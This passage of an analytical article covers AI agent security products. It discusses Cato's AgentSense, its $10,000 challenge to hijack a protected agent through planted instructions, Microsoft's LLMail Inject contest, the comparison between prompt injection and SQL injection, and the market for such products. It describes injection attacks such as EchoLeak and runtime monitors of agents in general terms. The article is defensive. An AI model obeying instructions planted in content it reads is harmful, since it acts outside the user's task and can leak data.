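AgentSense, which Cato launched in November 2026, closely follows the argument Getz made in 2025. The Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that AgentSense continuously checks whether an agent's decisions and results match the user's original intent (*Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ*, 2026). It looks at how untrusted content affects the agent's behaviour and doesn't depend on recognising known attacks. Cato claims it can therefore also counter unknown vulnerabilities.

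In a March blog post, Cato Networks (2026) had already called for real-time checks on agents' actions, including tool requests outside an agent's job, and for preventing agents from using untrusted data sources. Taken literally, the second measure would stop an attack like EchoLeak, but it would also stop an email assistant from reading customers' messages. The company's documentation describes a record of each agent's prompts, responses, tool calls and policy violations, which investigators can use to reconstruct an attack. Getz had asked for this kind of record in his post.

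Cato launched AgentSense with a public challenge, offering $10,000 to each of the first three people who could plant instructions in material a protected agent was working with and make the agent do something outside its task. 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 24 November, adds that AgentSense is part of Cato's main platform and that existing licensed customers can use it. Cato planned to use any weaknesses the entrants found to improve the product.

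Both reports quote Shlomo Kramer, Cato's founder and chief executive, but not Getz. Kramer said autonomous agents need security mechanisms that can prevent harmful actions, and compared controlling their behaviour to financial controls. Neither report describes Getz's role in the product, though it is reasonable to guess that he influenced it because it is so close to his own argument.

Neither report names a winner. A successful attack would reveal a real weakness, but a lack of winners would mean little unless we knew how many people tried and how skilled they were. The contest also doesn't measure false alarms, and an agent that refused every task would be impossible to hijack. *AgentRedBench* avoids this problem by also scoring whether the agent finished the user's legitimate task.

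Microsoft ran a more informative contest from December 2024 to February 2025, also with $10,000 in prizes. *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025) explains that teams attacked several defences separately and then all of them together, on two different models. The defences included text classifiers, a model acting as a judge, and a method of marking outside text. This design lets researchers see which defence stopped an attack and whether combining defences helped. A similar test of AgentSense would run the same attacks and the same legitimate tasks with the product switched on, switched off, and replaced by a good classifier.

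## Deciding whether AI needs its own security tools

A company that wants guardrails for its agents can buy a product made for AI or extend the security tools it already has. Getz has argued for dedicated AI products since Aim's launch in January 2024.

### What Getz has claimed

Getz wrote in *Introducing Aim* that securing generative AI takes "more than a new feature in a generic security tool". He told FinSMEs early in 2024 that established suppliers had tried to adapt their products quickly but lacked the capabilities the new risks required.

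His clearest example was data loss prevention (DLP) software, which is meant to stop confidential information from leaving a company. He told FinSMEs (2024) that it could not "see and analyze at a prompt level". A DLP tool that only checks email attachments doesn't see what an employee types into a chatbot, but its maker could fix that by connecting it to the browser. Analysing prompts is harder, because a tool that looks for card numbers or copies of known documents will miss an employee who describes a planned merger in her own words. Detecting that takes software that can interpret language, which an established supplier could also build or buy. Getz may have been right about the products of 2024, but he didn't show that their makers couldn't catch up.

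In Geneva that November, Getz extended the claim to agents, which he thought the existing security stack could not guard. He wrote afterwards that agents need more sophisticated oversight than traditional data governance provides. He went furthest in September 2025. On joining Cato, he recalled believing that AI would become a foundation of cybersecurity alongside network, endpoint, identity, data and cloud, and a week later he called agent security "a new frontier for cybersecurity".

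Getz does not mention application security in these statements, so any contrast between it and AI security is inferred from his remarks. Application security is the established practice of finding, fixing and blocking flaws in software that a company builds or runs. It is the obvious comparison because agents are software, and Getz told the Geneva panel that they are "just applications".

Getz's position could mean that AI security is a distinct technical problem, that it needs separate products, or that it needs its own team or budget. A company could accept the technical claim without buying anything new.

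### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Many websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by adding whatever the customer types to the end of a command. A customer who types 1042 produces `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 1042`, and the database returns that order. If an attacker types `1042 OR 1=1`, the database returns every order, because 1=1 is always true. This is called SQL injection, and like prompt injection, it works because the system treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

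Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The shop sends the database a command with a blank for the order number, and sends the customer's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so it can only treat `1042 OR 1=1` as an order number.

Language models have no equivalent of the blank. David C, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Labels and training don't change that. He thinks there's a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

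Testing is also less conclusive, because a model may answer the same input differently each time. If the shop's developers fix the order form and send the malicious text again, one failed attack is good evidence that the fix works. But suppose an email containing a prompt injection succeeds against an assistant once in every 50 attempts on average. A tester who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no successful attack (0.98¹⁰), and would need 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

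This is good support for Getz on the technical claim, at least for prompt injection. Much of the rest of application security still applies:

- **Least privilege.** David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its rights should drop to that person's rights. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open internal contracts.
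- **Vulnerability numbering and patching.** EchoLeak and CurXecute both received numbers in the ordinary public catalogue, and the software makers fixed them. Aim Security even advertised EchoLeak's number as a distinction, calling it the first that Microsoft had issued for an AI flaw requiring no action from customers.
- **Supply-chain checks.** Companies already examine the outside software they depend on, and an MCP server is outside software. Getz himself described AI as adding "a new layer of complexity" to this long-standing concern.

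Patching carries over to AI less well than the others. A parameterised query permanently closes the hole in the order form. But Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed one route out of Copilot, and Simonovich later found three more attacks.

AI also creates more work for conventional application security. Forrester's *Agentic Development Security* warns that AI coding tools often leave out input checks and build database queries by joining pieces of text, which allows SQL injection. The research firm concludes that application security needs to run continuously rather than as occasional scans, but describes its proposed replacement as a new approach that no single product category covers.

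David C fears a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if companies put language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection was common for years and peaked around 2010, after databases had become a standard part of websites. It became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults.

### Whether a distinct problem needs a distinct product

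David C says companies can't remove the risk of prompt injection with a product and should beware of any supplier that claims to "stop" it. He would rather they reduce the harm a successful injection can do by setting fixed limits outside the model, such as a cap on payments. A company may already have such limits.

Those limits aren't enough on their own, though, because a payment system can receive a valid request from an authorised agent with no indication that a stranger's email prompted it. Some tool has to connect the email, the model's output and the payment, and conventional products generally weren't built to do that. This is a better argument for a specialised product than Getz's general claim that old tools are inadequate. Cato's claim for AgentSense is also more modest than the one David C warns about, since Cato promises that it will block harmful actions, but not that it will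 keep the model from being manipulated.

Established security companies have paid large sums for such products. In August 2025 SentinelOne, which sells software that protects computers and servers, agreed to buy the Israeli start-up Prompt Security for about $250 million. Cato's larger purchase of Aim followed within a month. CTech reported that young companies with modest revenues attracted nine-figure deals that summer.

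The sales suggest Getz was right that established suppliers lacked something they wanted. Otherwise SentinelOne and Cato could have built it themselves for less. But a high price during a rush of acquisitions doesn't show how well a product works. The sales also made two specialist companies part of broader ones.

When Cato Networks bought Aim, customers could still use Aim's product separately. Cato promised to add Aim's functions to its main platform in early 2026 and to move existing customers to it. It did so on 17 March 2026 with Cato AI Security, which covers employees' use of AI tools, applications that customers build themselves, and autonomous agents. All three use the same control panel and rules engine.

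SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks rolls out Neural Edge and AI Security* (2026) quotes a customer, Marc Crudgington of Crane Worldwide Logistics, who was pleased that the product "isn't another console or separate enforcement layer". His team could manage AI with the rules engine and stored data that already protected its network. Getz had recommended almost the opposite in 2024, a platform dedicated to AI. Crudgington may not be typical, since suppliers choose the customers they quote at a launch.

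Getz could reasonably reply that a company can sell specialist methods inside a broad platform. Cato uses Aim's technology behind the shared control panel, and it has installed graphics processors at more than 85 network sites to run AI models on customers' traffic, which is a lot of equipment for a mere feature. The same has happened in other fields on Getz's list. Palo Alto Networks, a broad security supplier, bought the identity-security company CyberArk in a deal that CTech put at $25 billion, and identity security is still a specialism.

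He has come close to making this reply. In the *Cool Vendor* post he said the sale gave Aim "the best of both worlds", meaning its own expertise and Cato's resources. In March 2026 he said customers could govern AI without "adding operational complexity". Neither remark explains how a field that needed its own platform in 2024 could fit into a network company's platform two years later.

Cato's chief executive, Kramer (2026), was more explicit that AI needs separate security tools, writing in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity* that it needs security architecture "not adapted from tools designed for a different problem". Cato's platform was designed to carry and inspect network traffic, so Kramer's position makes sense only if the technology from Aim counts as the new architecture.

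Agent security sold through a network can also miss some of what agents do. An agent and an MCP server on the same laptop can exchange text without sending it across the network, and an agent inside another company's cloud service may do all its work there. Cato claims complete visibility of AI interactions. A buyer should test this claim with its own agents, including those that can be monitored only with extra software on the laptop or a connection to the cloud service.

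### How analysts divide the market

Jonathan Care, lead analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects some kinds of AI security product to last and others to be absorbed into larger ones. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, he compared AI security to fraud detection, a market he used to cover. Early fraud products each did one job, such as recognising a customer's device. They became a market when buyers wanted to combine the products' signals and decide on each transaction as it happened.

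Care predicts that the lasting category of security products for agents will be those that decide at runtime what an agent may do, based partly on whom it is acting for. He expects model scanning and most posture management to become features of cloud, data or software-development products. He thinks separate tools for detecting prompt injection are "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model makers' own guardrails will absorb them. He cites Cisco's purchase of Astrix and 1Password's purchase of Apono as signs of this consolidation.

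Care expects most of the inventory, settings checks and model scans on Getz's September 2025 list to become features. The list also includes following an agent's actions and blocking harmful ones, which is close to what Care expects to survive. Care also predicts that model makers will absorb injection detection, but Kramer doesn't expect them to provide security for their own models.

Gartner divides the market differently. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would rise from $2.8 billion that year to $4.8 billion in 2027, and named four main areas:

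| Area | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million | Competition Gartner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | Many start-ups, with larger companies buying them |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | Many start-ups, with larger companies buying them |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | Major suppliers likely to keep their lead |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | Major suppliers likely to keep their lead |
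| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | No forecast |

Usage control means governing which AI tools people use and how, while a gateway is a checkpoint for AI traffic. The biggest named area is a form of application security, so Gartner doesn't separate the two fields the way Getz's remarks imply. Almost half the money falls under "other", which suggests the categories are still unsettled.

Gartner advises companies to combine their existing security systems with specialised tools. It says traditional tools often treat AI applications like any other software and need significant updates, a milder claim than saying they can't do the job. Getz's own *Cool Vendor* post reproduces an earlier Gartner framework that lists traditional, non-AI protection among its five functions.

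Gartner has also described a market for "guardian agents", which supervise other agents and block risky actions. Gartner favours guardians that are independent of the platforms on which the agents run, according to *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, a Cato Networks page promoting the February 2026 guide. That is a reason not to rely only on Microsoft to watch Copilot, for example, but it isn't a reason to avoid broad security platforms, and Gartner listed Cato as one of those.

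Research firms sell reports about markets, so they have a reason to name new ones. In *The Rise of UADP*, softwareanalyst argues that the security architecture for agents is "not entirely new" and mainly combines existing fields, but the firm still coined a category for it.

Companies' current practice is less favourable to Getz. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general tools and processes they already had, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. The survey didn't measure how well any of these work. The result surprised Zeltser. He thinks starting with existing tools makes sense, but advises companies to check what those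 tools cover.

### Who is responsible for agents

In *With AI, the Future of Business Growth and Efficiency* (2024), Getz said existing security chiefs should guide AI adoption across the company. He hasn't asked for a separate AI security department, and after Geneva he welcomed the committees that many organisations were setting up to oversee AI.

Large companies have only partly followed this advice. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of security chiefs by the advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. The security chief had primary responsibility for AI governance at 26 per cent of companies with revenue under $1 billion, 11 per cent of those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 7 per cent of larger ones. At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI most often had the job. Only 73 security chiefs from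 the largest companies answered, so 7 per cent is about five people, but the decline across all three groups is large. Between 15 and 19 per cent said no single executive was accountable.

Large companies are also appointing heads of AI security, according to the same survey. That supports the case for specialist staff, although these heads could still report to the existing security chief.

SecurityBrief UK reports that nearly all of the 650 security chiefs surveyed by the software company Splunk counted AI governance and risk management among their responsibilities. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because an executive can share a duty without having the final say. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies may blame security chiefs for incidents they lacked the authority to prevent.

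Responsibility for individual agents is even less clear. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 28 per cent said security or IT, 25 per cent development or engineering, and 18 per cent business or product owners, while 15 per cent were unsure.

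There is little evidence on whether companies budget separately for AI agent security. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a February survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs. On average, 6 per cent of security budgets went to the risks of AI agents, but 97 per cent of respondents expected a serious agent-driven security or fraud incident within a year. Arkose sells protection against such incidents, and the 6 per cent figure doesn't show whether companies had a separate budget for agents or were estimating a share of general spending.

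Getz asked in Geneva for each agent to have an owner, and a new department wouldn't by itself achieve that. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report that the agent-security company Zenity paid for, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was that 26 to 50 per cent of agents had one. A company whose agents lack owners could start by naming an owner for each one, whichever security product it buys.
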